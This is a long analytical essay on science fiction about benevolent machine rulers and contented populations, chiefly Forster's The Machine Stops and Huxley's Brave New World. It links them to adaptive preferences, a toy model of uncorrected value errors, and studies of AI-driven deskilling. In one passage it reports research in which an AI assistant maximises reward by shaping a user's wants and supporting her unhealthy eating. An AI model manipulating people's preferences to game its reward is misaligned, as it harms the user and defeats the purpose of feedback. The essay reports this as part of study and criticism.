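# Fiction about benevolent machine rulers and contented populations

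## What these stories share and how far a story can count as evidence

In science fiction about benevolent machine rulers, a well-meaning authority, usually a machine, runs a society whose members are content, but the reader comes to think that their lives have gone wrong. An early example is E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which humanity lives underground in the care of a worldwide machine. Aldous Huxley, Jack Williamson, Isaac Asimov and Iain M. Banks all wrote versions, and since the 1990s other writers have applied the idea to superintelligent AI. Huxley's rulers are human, but he is included because he worked out in detail how a government might produce contentment on purpose.

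These stories are of practical interest because some people now propose AI stewardship, an arrangement in which advanced AI would look after civilization on humanity's behalf. The stories depict something like it at length, and often memorably, but it is not obvious how much evidence such depictions provide.

### The common pattern

A machine ruler is a machine that decides how a society runs, whether or not anyone calls it a government. Forster's Machine fits this definition, even though its people regard it in theory as their tool and a Central Committee makes the announcements.

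The ruler in these stories tries to do what it believes is good for people, so the plot doesn't need a villain. Mustapha Mond, a Controller in Huxley's novel, gave up physics to work for other people's happiness, and he admits that he sometimes regrets it.

The ruler's aim itself is wrong, which is called a value error. If a ruler wants everyone fed but miscounts the harvest, people go hungry, which is hard to miss, and the ruler corrects its count. But if a ruler wants everyone comfortable, and comfort is only part of what makes a life good, all its measurements come back fine and nothing like a famine exposes the mistake.

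The people living under a ruler's value error are the most likely to complain, and their complaints, meaning any signs of dissatisfaction, might expose the error to the ruler or anyone else. For the story to work, the complaints have to disappear, and writers have found four ways to remove them.

A ruler can remove complaint after it arises, with drugs or surgery. In Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), Mond describes the drug *soma* as something to fall back on if anything should go wrong. A ruler can also prevent complaint through upbringing. In the same novel, the director of a human hatchery tells his students that all conditioning aims at "making people like their unescapable social destiny". Complaint can also fade without anyone intending it. In *The Machine Stops*, the music develops a fault, people protest, nobody mends it, and in time "they resented the defects no longer", because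 their standard for how good it ought to be has fallen. Finally, people may not complain because life really is good, a possibility left open by Banks's novels about the Culture, a spacefaring civilization under the care of machine Minds.

A ruler that listens only for complaint hears the same silence in all four cases. In one of them the silence is correct.

### Adaptive preference

Philosophers call wants that shrink to fit the circumstances "adaptive preferences", a term that comes from the social theorist Jon Elster. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) explained the idea with the fable of a starving fox who cannot reach the grapes hanging high on a trellis and declares that they are sour. La Fontaine's version, which Elster placed at the head of the chapter of the same name, ends with the poet asking whether this was not better than complaining.

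Elster argued that a utilitarian who judges an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants will see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he is convinced he will never get them, so his preferences can hardly justify withholding them. Elster called such a preference adaptive, meaning that people form it by fitting their wants to what is available.

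Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, notes that the fox is a slightly inaccurate illustration of this, because it wrongly believes the grapes are sour. A fox that stopped wanting the grapes would be making no mistake, and its wants would be satisfied. That case is the troubling one for contented populations, because nobody in them need believe anything false. Holton also distinguishes the fox, whose wants change "behind his back", from the Stoic or the Buddhist, who deliberately sets out to want less. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* traces the fox's change to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of wanting what one cannot have.

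Adapting is not always a misfortune. Someone who can no longer climb mountains and comes to love chess has lost something, but it would be strange to call their pleasure in chess bogus. But if people come to want whatever is on offer, their satisfaction is not evidence that the offer was good. Holton gives the limiting case, in which people with infinitely adaptive preferences end up satisfied whatever anyone does. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel gives the adaptiveness of preferences as one of his reasons for doubting that an AI should simply serve the preferences people reveal by their choices.

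### A worked example

A little arithmetic makes the mechanism exact. The numbers are purely illustrative and come from no study or story.

In a simple example, people want some good at a level of 10, which is the right level, and the ruler supplies 8. They complain in proportion to the gap between what they want and what they get. Each year the ruler responds by closing 10% of the remaining gap, while people get used to having less and their wants fall by 30% of it.

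| Year | What people want | What they get | Complaint (want minus supply) | Real shortfall (10 minus supply) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 9.40 | 8.20 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 9.04 | 8.32 | 0.72 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 8.62 | 8.46 | 0.16 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 8.51 | 8.50 | 0.01 | 1.50 |

Wants and supply both settle at 8.5, so complaints stop, but three quarters of the original error remains. The ruler's records show ten years of steady improvement, and it did respond to every complaint it received.

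The general result is short. Correction and drift close the gap between them, each in proportion to its speed, so:

remaining error = gap × drift / (drift + correction)

With these numbers that is 2 × 0.3 / 0.4 = 1.5. Swapping the rates, so that the ruler corrects 30% a year and wants drift by only 10%, lowers the remaining error to 0.5. But the complaint column stays the same in every year, because it depends only on the sum of the two rates. Someone who sees only the complaints therefore cannot tell the attentive ruler from the neglectful one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that an AI system that satisfies expressed preferences may be respecting people's agency or shaping what they come to want, and that their satisfaction does not show which.

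Worse, a ruler trying to minimize complaint gains as much from speeding up the drift as from fixing the music. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, describes a household version. Alice's AI assistant is rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it earns the most reward by ignoring what she first asked for and supporting her unhealthy eating.

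The formula depends on the simplifying assumptions that the rates are constant, complaint tracks the gap, and the ruler knows only the complaints. If the ruler also has a record of the original 10 and works towards it, the drift does no harm. The example also covers only falling standards. A drug leaves wants at 10 but silences the complaint, while conditioning starts people off wanting 8, so no complaints are recorded from the first year.

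The most important assumption is that 10 was the right level. If 8 was the sensible level all along, and 10 came from greed or habit, the same figures describe a population becoming more sensible under a ruler that has overspent by half a point. Only the last column would change, and nobody in the society can see it.

### What a story can show

A story does roughly the same job as that table. It can show that a mechanism is coherent, in that each step could follow from the one before, and people could end up quiet while getting less than they are due, without anyone lying to them. This is a counterexample to the claim that a contented population must be well governed. But stories, however many there are, can't show how often the mechanism would operate in the world.

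Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the classic warning against treating stories as evidence in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He argues partly that storytellers have to entertain, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity goes extinct without warning, however probable that may be. But even a scrupulous author would have a problem, because a story can't express probabilities. A novelist can't give the hero a sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. The novelist has to choose one future and fill it with detail, and a single short label then brings in all those questionable details at once.

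People do not exactly believe these stories, but as Yudkowsky describes it, they reason from a film's events as though they were history from another planet. His examples were *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Quieter stories seem, if anything, easier to misuse in this way, since a thoughtful novel doesn't put readers on guard as a killer robot does. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, points out that Asimov's Laws of Robotics are a storytelling device, yet they have become so familiar that a 100-page US Navy report referred to them.

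*Brave New World* contains its own fictional evidence. Mond defends his caste system by citing an experiment in which 22,000 members of the top caste, left to themselves on Cyprus, were at civil war within six years. Huxley made up the experiment, so it is not evidence about how clever people behave, though the speech is effective enough that readers may feel it is. Huxley also decided whether the book's contented population could rebel. In *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness*, Farrell (2023) reports that the manuscript revisions made the character who looks likeliest to lead a revolt a worse and weaker man, and thinks that Huxley probably first intended him to lead one.

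None of this rules out using a story as a counterexample, or as a source of possibilities to investigate. Yudkowsky would partly object to the second use. He thinks the worst damage comes from letting other people's imaginations replace one's own, so that a debate that opens with *The Matrix* never reaches the possibilities no scriptwriter thought of. Similarly, people watching for a drug like *soma* may overlook a slow change in what they expect of a doctor or a newspaper.

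### The reader's seat

These stories also differ from the situation they depict because the author gives the reader a view that the subjects lack. Forster's narrator states that the defects remained while people stopped minding them, but nobody inside the Machine can put those two facts together for long. The reader is an outside observer whose standards the ruler has not shaped, and the author lets that observer be sure of what happened.

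The author has usually also made sure that the observer is disgusted. Emelie Jonsson says that Forster depicts corrupted behaviour in his story to create aversion in his readers. Aversion is a weak guide to whether a life is bad, because the world readers live in has shaped their standards too. Huxley's ruler, Mond, makes this point when the Savage, an outsider, calls the World State horrible. He replies that actual happiness "always looks pretty squalid" beside the over-compensations for misery. Mond's reply is fair, and a reader who has adapted to the present world cannot dismiss it. In a novel the value error is there because the author put it there, whereas a real population under a machine ruler would have to discover it without a narrator's help.

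Nor are the stories a fair sample of possible futures. A society that is content and right to be content gives a novelist very little to work with, so a hidden flaw will turn up in fiction far more reliably than it need turn up anywhere else. Surveys of such fiction are informative about what people hope and dread. The best-known is by Stephen Cave and Dihal, from 2019, who sort English-language Western stories about AI into four hopes, each with a fear attached:

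- immortality, with the fear of losing one's humanity in pursuit of it
- ease, or freedom from drudgery, with the fear of obsolescence
- gratification, with the fear that people come to prefer machines to one another
- dominance, the power to protect all this, with the fear of an uprising

Stories about contented populations mostly belong to the middle two pairs, where the fear is what happens when the hope comes true. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports a poll of 1,078 members of the British public on all eight ideas. Forty-four percent recognized the idea of computers becoming more powerful than humans. Only 20% recognized the idea that AI might cater to people's desires so well that they prefer it to human company, and 16% the idea of AI as a perfect friend. The perfect friend is classed as a hope, but 30% felt concerned about it and 11% excited.

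Cave and colleagues admit that the poll's wording for obsolescence overlapped with its wording for alienation, and they consider the 14 respondents who mentioned fiction too few to show whether films shape opinion. Still, the figures suggest that the public is much more familiar with the idea of a machine that seizes power than with the idea of one that pleases people.

### What to ask of each story

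These plots can't show how likely their outcomes are, but it is useful to check whether the parts of each one could exist outside the book. Those parts are the error, whatever hides it, whoever can see it, and whatever could correct it. The error may lie in the ruler's aim or only in faulty machinery. It may be hidden by a drug, an upbringing or a falling standard, or there may be no error to hide. The person who can see it may be a character or only the reader. In the arithmetic above, complaint could not correct the error because it stopped while most of the error remained. A written record of the original standard could have done so, provided that somebody kept it, the ruler consulted it, and the standard had been right to begin with.

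## Forster, 1909: people stop noticing that things have got worse

Writers before Forster had also worried about people who let machines look after them. Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that destroyed its modern machinery after a scholar argued that machines were evolving and would become the masters. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895), a traveller visits a distant future where the Eloi, a pretty and childlike people, live on the surface without work. The Morlocks, who live underground, keep them clothed and then eat them. The Eloi are content, but the traveller meets them long after their decline, so he can only guess how it happened. Forster instead showed a decline in progress, within one woman's lifetime. He later wrote, in the preface to his collected stories, that he had been reacting against one of Wells's earlier heavens.

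### Vashti's room

*The Machine Stops* opens in a small hexagonal room underground, where a woman named Vashti sits in a mechanical armchair. Buttons bring her food, music, clothing, literature and a hot bath. She knows several thousand people but has not met any of them face to face for months, and she gives ten-minute lectures on the history of music without leaving her chair. Her son Kuno lives on the other side of the earth. When he asks her to visit, she answers that she can already see him on the glowing plate she holds in her hands.

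The plate doesn't transmit nuances of expression, only a general idea of a person. Vashti thinks this is good enough, and the narrator remarks that the human race had long since accepted "good enough". So people have lowered their standards before anything in the story breaks.

A written record could preserve a standard, but the one these people have is only a manual. A Central Committee publishes the Book of the Machine, and everyone keeps a copy. If Vashti is cold or at a loss for a word, she looks up which button to press in the Book. It explains how to summon music but doesn't describe how the music should sound. She kisses it three times before she consults the air-ship timetable.

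Vashti is not happy in any ordinary sense. She calls the new food horrible and finds her bed too large, but complaining about the bed is useless because beds are the same size all over the world and a second size would mean vast alterations to the Machine. It does not occur to her that people could arrange life differently. Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster's 'The Machine Stops'* (2021) notes that one bad lecture is enough to make her long for euthanasia. An essay in UnHerd recounts that the authorities refuse her requests because too many people want to die and deaths may not exceed births. So many requests are about as plain a sign of misery as a population could give, but the people who run the Machine treat them as a problem of numbers.

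### What Kuno can see

Vashti eventually makes the journey, and hates it. The air-ship smells faintly, and sunlight comes through a faulty blind. When she stumbles, an attendant puts out a hand to steady her, and Vashti is outraged because people no longer touch one another. Over the Himalayas she asks the attendant to cover the window, since the mountains give her no ideas.

Kuno tells her that he has been outside, which he would not say through the Machine. He had seen the stars from an air-ship and wanted to look at them from the ground. He walked to build up his strength, found a hole in a railway tunnel, and climbed out without a permit.

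Kuno realizes that the Machine hums only when he reaches a place without the sound and the silence hurts his ears. Forster prepares for this earlier, when the narrator mentions that Vashti does not notice the hum because she was born with it in her ears. People who live with a constant sound that is present everywhere cannot hear it, however intelligent they are.

He also learned that he could breathe the outer air, though it was painful, and that people live on the surface, which Vashti believes is lifeless. When the Mending Apparatus, the machinery that repairs faults, sent out flexible arms to drag him back, a woman ran to help him and the arms killed her.

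Kuno sees the stars from an air-ship. The air-ships are left over from an earlier age and still run, mostly empty, because it was easier to keep them than to stop them. They have skylights because their builders still liked to look at things. If the administration had scrapped the ships, Kuno would probably have had nothing to be curious about.

Kuno also cannot pass on what he has learned. Vashti hears his whole account but does not come to judge her own life by the better standard he describes. She concludes that he is mad and blasphemous, and goes home.

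### Complained of, accepted, forgotten

In the years after Kuno's escape in *The Machine Stops*, the authorities abolish the respirators people need to visit the surface. People accept this quietly, apart from a few lecturers who have lost access to their subject matter. Even they give in when they find that a lecture on the sea is no less stimulating if they compile it from other lectures on the sea.

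The intellectuals in Forster's story distrust first-hand ideas as disturbed by love and fear, and prefer ideas that have passed through many commentators. They think the ideal historian of the French Revolution would describe the events as if people living under the Machine had carried them out. A past described this way always resembles the present, so nobody can use it to see that something has got worse.

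Religion also comes back, and people who had been kissing the Book in private now worship the Machine openly. Meanwhile each technician knows his own part of the work better and his neighbour's less, until nobody understands the whole.

Then Kuno, whom the authorities have moved to a room near his mother's, calls to tell her that the Machine is stopping. The phrase means nothing to her, although she has noticed a gasping sigh at the climax of the symphonies she listens to. She complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to fix it. When nothing happens, she threatens to go to the Central Committee, but learns that it takes no personal complaints and that she must complain through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. She asks whether others have complained, and the Committee refuses to answer because the question is "unmechanical".

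Vashti therefore never finds out whether she is unusually irritable or whether millions of others are complaining too. Neither does anyone else with a fault in the wall or the bath, and the officials who could add up the complaints don't want to.

The sigh stops annoying Vashti, and she comes to hear it as part of the melody. The artificial fruit goes mouldy, the bath water starts to stink, and the poetry machine produces bad rhymes. People complain bitterly about all of it at first, then put up with it and forget.

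People who have merely given up complaining about the fruit still know that it used to be better and would say so if asked, so a ruler who had stopped hearing complaints could still learn the truth with a decent questionnaire. Once people have forgotten, the questionnaire no longer works, because they will honestly report that the fruit is fine. In the arithmetic of the previous section, this is the point at which wants have drifted down to meet supply. Forster goes further with Vashti, who not only wants less from the music but now hears the fault as part of it.

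### Why it ends in collapse and not revolt

People finally protest when, one day, beds fail to appear all over the world. Forster explains dryly that mankind had not yet become adaptable enough to do without sleep. People can come to like a spoiled symphony, but they still need as much sleep and air as before.

Even so, they suspect that somebody has been meddling with the Machine, rather than blaming the Machine itself. They want him punished with Homelessness, which means expulsion to the surface to die. The Committee calms them by admitting that the Mending Apparatus is out of order. People receive the admission very well, and a popular lecturer urges everyone to wait patiently for the Apparatus to recover.

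A revolt would need many who thought the arrangement was bad and knew that others agreed. But people live alone, the Committee keeps their complaints separate, and their religion treats criticism as impiety. The Committee is not a tyrant, and seizing its offices would not help, since its members don't know how to mend the Machine either. So the Machine runs until it breaks down. The air goes foul, communications stop, and the sudden silence kills thousands. Vashti and Kuno find each other in the ruins and die there, taking some comfort in the thought of the people on the surface.

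The story has a weakness if it is read as a warning against ceasing to complain. Nobody understood the whole Machine by the time the music went wrong, so louder and more persistent complaints might not have saved anybody. People would have had to complain a generation or so earlier, when somebody could still have done the repairs, but the music was fine then. They could have noticed at that time that knowledge was being lost, though that is much harder to notice than a sigh in a symphony.

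### Do people lose the skill?

In Forster's story, people who rely on a machine lose the skill it replaces, and they also lose the standard by which they would notice the loss. The first can happen without the second. Someone who tries to speak a school language after twenty years will usually know that they have forgotten it.

The best-known recent evidence about skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors' performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths at the end of 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial,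 so the software was on some days and off on others. The study compares examinations without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those on "off" days in the three months after.

The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

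The study was still a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed up capacity, and the centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Doctors may have hurried because they had more patients, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Rates fell furthest at the centres that had done best beforehand, as one would expect if their earlier results were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the finding an early signal, and its search found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in this way.

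A Norwegian trial has since looked for the effect and did not find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in a fixed order: before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies. The Norwegian team counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

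| Study and doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure, 0.69, is below that range. The inexperienced doctors did better with AI and seemed to keep some gain afterwards, but that gain almost disappeared (odds ratio 1.03) once the researchers adjusted for which doctor carried out each examination.

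It isn't a conclusive refutation, though. When researchers measured the Polish doctors without AI, those doctors were still using it on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may wear off once doctors stop using AI. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, in one case 14. A count of larger polyps might also miss a decline if doctors were mainly overlooking small ones.

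Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline in the three years after AI was introduced. A published comment on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

With so few doctors, my reading is tentative, but a lapse of attention seems to fit the evidence better than a lost ability. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. That is a smaller decline than that of Forster's people, who can hardly walk.

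The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. A random half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which the paper reports as a 17% gap, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

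The researchers watched the screen recordings to find out why. Programmers without AI ran into more errors, a median of three against one, and had to work out what had gone wrong. The biggest gap in quiz scores was on the debugging questions. Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had the AI write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. Those groups are tiny, and because the programmers chose their own way of working, the stronger ones may simply have asked better questions.

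The experiment lasted about an hour, but a much larger school trial points the same way. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, reports that access to a basic GPT-4 tutor raised about a thousand students' scores on practice problems by 48% and lowered their scores on a later unaided exam by 17%, compared with students who had no AI. The same review covers a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) includes a trial in which the ChatGPT group did better on an unassisted test of skill, by 0.67 standard deviations. So AI can teach as well as replace, and much depends on whether learners still do the work or, like Vashti in her armchair, have it all done for them.

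### Do people notice?

The doctors in the two colonoscopy studies weren't asked whether they thought their performance had changed. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the Polish researchers, said the results were a surprise (Rogelberg, 2025, in *Fortune*). His surprise is consistent with nobody in the clinics having noticed a change, but it doesn't show what the doctors knew.

Shen and Tamkin asked programmers how much they had learned, and those who had used AI rated their own learning lower than the others did. Some wrote that they had been lazy or still had a lot of gaps in their understanding. This counts against Forster's idea that people stop noticing decline, at least over an hour. But the programmers answered the survey after a quiz that had just shown them what they couldn't do. Vashti never takes such a test, and it is unclear whether the programmers would have rated themselves so accurately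 without one.

The Polish figures come closer to Forster's second claim, although the people whose standard may have slipped are researchers rather than doctors. The detection rate was 25.3% on days with AI and 22.4% on days without it. Anyone who compared only those two figures would conclude that the software was helping, and would miss the decline from 28.4% before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomized trials may have overstated the benefit of AI for this reason, because the doctors in the comparison group were already used to having it. The effect may be small if the Norwegian results are nearer the truth.

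### Is this just progress?

People have always let skills go when a machine made them unnecessary, and few of them regret it. Shen and Tamkin give the example of accounting software, which freed professionals from raw calculation to look for better tax strategies. Vashti makes the same argument when she thinks, with some amusement, of the days when people travelled for fresh air instead of having it brought to them. She is right as a general point. If AI found more adenomas than any unaided doctor ever had, and was always available, a fall in doctors' unaided detection rate would matter little.

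Some skills only look obsolete, because somebody still has to check what the machine produces. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the skill that suffered most was finding errors in code, which a person supervising an AI programmer needs. They expect the effect to be larger with tools that write code with less human involvement.

Forster's own reply is about what happens when the machine fails. When a calculator breaks, its owner borrows another, and plenty of people can still do long division. The Machine supplies air, food, beds and conversation to the entire population, so a fault affects Sumatra and Wessex on the same day. Nobody can repair it, and the authorities have abolished the respirators that would have given people a chance to leave. Each of those changes was reasonable by itself, and hardly anyone was using the respirators. Losing a skill is tolerable while there is something to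 fall back on, but in the story the fallback disappears at about the same time as the skill, because nobody seems to need either.

Neither the clinics nor the programmers are anywhere near that position. The Norwegian doctors gave up their software and carried on about as well as before. Still, the studies depended on people who worked without AI, and they are not always easy to find. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, 25% did so despite explicit warnings. In Poland, the decline came to light only because a trial required the centres to switch the software off on certain days. A hospital that used it every day would have no unaided rate for comparison. But patients who come in on days without the software may get a slightly worse examination, and a manager who looked only at the current figures would have a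 good case for abolishing those days.

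## Huxley, 1932: contentment produced on purpose

Ten human World Controllers govern the planet in *Brave New World*. Readers meet one of them, Mustapha Mond, who is responsible for Western Europe. Mond makes the fullest case in the fiction covered here for a ruler who gets people to like the lives it assigns them. A machine ruler could use the same methods and give the same reasons.

Like Forster, Huxley began by reacting against Wells. He later recalled that Wells's *Men Like Gods* irritated him so much that he planned a parody before finishing it, and that he then became so interested in the idea of a bad utopia that he forgot about Wells. The World State, the government in *Brave New World*, plans its people's contentment in great detail, whereas nobody plans the decline in Forster's *The Machine Stops*.

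### The methods

The state begins conditioning people to be content before they are born. It grows embryos in bottles and sorts them into five castes, from the Alphas, who run things, down to the Epsilons, who do the simplest labour. For the three lower castes, technicians make a single egg divide into as many as 96 identical embryos. They also give the lower castes less oxygen, which stunts them. Embryos that will become workers in the tropics pass through cold tunnels under hard X-rays, so that they already hate the cold at birth.

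When babies of the Delta caste crawl towards bright books and flowers in the nursery, the nurses set off sirens and then electric shocks. After about 200 repetitions, the children will avoid books and flowers for life.

Sleep-teaching comes next. The director of the hatchery says it failed to teach facts. A boy who had heard a sentence about the Nile all night could recite it but couldn't name the longest river in Africa. Attitudes don't require understanding, so the state teaches those instead. Small children of the Beta caste hear a voice under their pillows telling them that Alphas work terribly hard, that Gammas are stupid, and that they are glad to be Betas. They hear it 120 times a night, three nights a week, for thirty months. Eventually, the director says, the suggestions make up the child's whole mind, and "all these suggestions are our suggestions".

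This conditioning goes further than an adaptive preference. Elster's fox wanted the grapes at first, but a Delta has never wanted a book, so no one can appeal to an earlier desire.

The drug *soma* relieves whatever distress is left, as euphoride does in Williamson's later robot stories. The only riot in the book breaks out when John, an outsider known as the Savage, throws a hospital's *soma* ration out of a window in front of the Deltas queuing for it. The police spray *soma* vapour and play a recorded speech about being happy and good, and the rioters are soon kissing one another.

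A few Alphas turn out wrong despite their conditioning. Helmholtz Watson writes slogans for a living and feels that he could write something better if he knew what it was. Mond sends such people to islands instead of having them killed. He says they will meet the most interesting men and women in the world there, and Helmholtz asks for an island with a bad climate because he thinks storms would help him write. The policy is humane, but it also removes the people who might have put a complaint into words.

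Mond censors science too. In one scene he reads a paper on a new theory of biology, admires its mathematics, and forbids its publication because it might lead the higher castes to think that life has some purpose beyond happiness. He admits to himself that the idea may well be true. Forster's Committee would not have recognized an error in its values, but Mond has considered that he may be making one and has stopped the inquiry, so better information would not correct him.

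### Mond's argument and John's

John grew up on a reservation in New Mexico, in a community that the state leaves unconditioned. His mother, a Beta, was stranded there before his birth, and he learned about the world largely from a volume of Shakespeare. After the riot the police bring him to Mond's study with Helmholtz and their friend Bernard Marx. The debate fills chapters 16 and 17 of *Brave New World*. Mond's side of it comes to something like this:

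1. People are happy when, in his words, "they get what they want, and they never want what they can't get."
2. They can live like that only in a stable society, because upheaval brings back fear, grief and frustration.
3. A society is stable only if most of its members do undemanding work all their lives and like it.
4. Breeding and conditioning can make them like it.
5. Tragedy, free research and religion grow out of loss and frustration, or else they unsettle people, so a stable society has no room for them.
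6. Happiness matters more than any of those things.
7. So the Controllers are right to breed and condition people, and to keep Shakespeare locked away.

Mond accepts that the fifth step is a real loss. He has read Shakespeare and keeps a Bible in his safe, and he admits that *Othello* is better than the films his people watch.

Mond's evidence for the third step is the Cyprus experiment. The Controllers settled 22,000 Alphas there with farms and factories, but the Alphas worked the land badly and went on strike. They schemed to escape dull jobs or to keep good ones. After a civil war had killed 19,000 of them, the survivors unanimously asked the Controllers to take over again. Mond concludes that the best population is shaped like an iceberg, with eight-ninths below the waterline.

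The Cyprus experiment would not prove Mond's point even if it had really happened. The state had bred and trained the settlers for the top jobs, and Mond himself says that an Alpha would go mad doing an Epsilon's work. So the experiment shows that Alphas cannot live without the other castes, but it has no bearing on people who have not been conditioned.

The state does not need all that dull work either. Mond says his Inventions Office is full of labour-saving plans that he won't use. When the state put all of Ireland on a four-hour day, the result was unrest and a large rise in *soma* consumption, because people did not know what to do with the extra time. But the state had taught these people from infancy to hate being alone and to enjoy nothing that doesn't need equipment. The third step is true in the World State because the state has already carried out the fourth.

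John attacks the sixth step. Quoting *Troilus and Cressida*, he says that a thing's value does not depend only on whether somebody wants it. He thinks that nobility, heroism and God are worth having, and that they come only to people who can suffer and be tempted. The World State has abolished suffering and temptation, so its people lack something important, however satisfied they are.

Mond answers each of John's objections. When John says that pleasure has degraded people, Mond asks what they were degraded from. He says that a happy, hard-working consumer is perfect by the World State's standard, and that one must judge by a single set of rules, as in a game. He calls heroism a symptom of political inefficiency, since people need heroes only when there are wars and divided loyalties. In place of danger, the state gives everyone a monthly dose of a drug that has all the bodily effects of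 rage and fear. John says that he wants real danger and claims the right to be unhappy. Mond lists what comes with that right, including cancer, hunger, lice and the constant fear of what may happen tomorrow, and after a long silence John claims them all.

John's last argument is brave, but it changes the subject. He had been arguing that the World State's people are worse off than they think, and he ends by asserting his own right to refuse to join them. That claim is much easier to defend, but it does nothing for the Deltas. Mond shrugs and tells him he is welcome, which sounds like agreement. Yet when John later asks to go to the islands with the others, Mond refuses because he wants to continue the experiment. John withdraws to an abandoned lighthouse, where he whips himself to stay pure. Sightseers come to watch, and he hangs himself.

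### Huxley's second thoughts

In his foreword to the 1946 edition, Huxley called this choice the most serious defect in the story. He had offered John only an insane life in Utopia or a primitive life in a village, a limit he had found amusing in 1932. If he rewrote the book, he said, he would add a community of exiles from the World State, living on the reservation, with a decentralized economy and cooperative politics. Its science would serve people instead of remaking them. Its people would still value happiness but put it second to the question of what human life is for.

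Huxley also admitted that John argues more rationally than a man with his upbringing would. The concession is larger than it looks because it means the case against Mond comes partly from Huxley himself, who needed a character to make it.

By 1946 Huxley thought that something like the World State might arrive within one century instead of six. An efficient dictatorship, he wrote, would not need to coerce its slaves, because they would love their servitude. He was gloomier still in *Brave New World Revisited* (1958), where he found his prophecies coming true much sooner than he had expected. He compared *soma* with the new tranquillizers, and sleep-teaching with a Californian prison camp that was playing moral messages under the pillows of volunteers. Someone whose mind others have manipulated, he wrote, does not know it. He saw no good reason why a thoroughly scientific dictatorship should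 ever fall.

Huxley's claim about how long such a regime would last goes beyond his evidence. He had good evidence that people can be influenced without noticing, but none that anyone could do this to everyone, for life, without mistakes. Even in his own novel, the conditioning fails on some people, and the state needs many islands to send them to.

Huxley disliked *soma* because people took it to avoid facing their lives. He did not object to contentment in itself, or even to drugs. His last novel, *Island* (1962), describes a happy society that he means readers to admire, where people take a drug to see their lives more clearly.

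### Who is fit to judge?

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill wrote that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side of the question. Mill's way to settle an argument like the one in Mond's study is to ask people who have experienced both kinds of life and accept the preference of most of them.

By Mill's test, a satisfaction survey in the World State would be worthless, since a Beta has never known any other life. Mond is the best-qualified judge in the book because he has done real physics and read the forbidden books, and has also lived comfortably among the contented. He chooses *soma* and games for other people but keeps Shakespeare for himself, and he tells Helmholtz that he almost envies him his exile. Mill would count that as a judgment against the World State by one of its own Controllers.

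But Mond's preference for physics shows what is better for someone with the mind to enjoy it. It doesn't show that an Epsilon, whom the state has deliberately made unable to follow a play, would be better off at the theatre. Mill's test gives grounds for condemning the stunting of embryos, but little guidance on how the stunted adults should live. A ruler who takes over such a population would have to decide that some other way.

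Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known argument that felt happiness is not enough. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing it was all real. He thought most people would refuse because they want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. He thought they also want to be a certain sort of person and to be in touch with something humans did not make.

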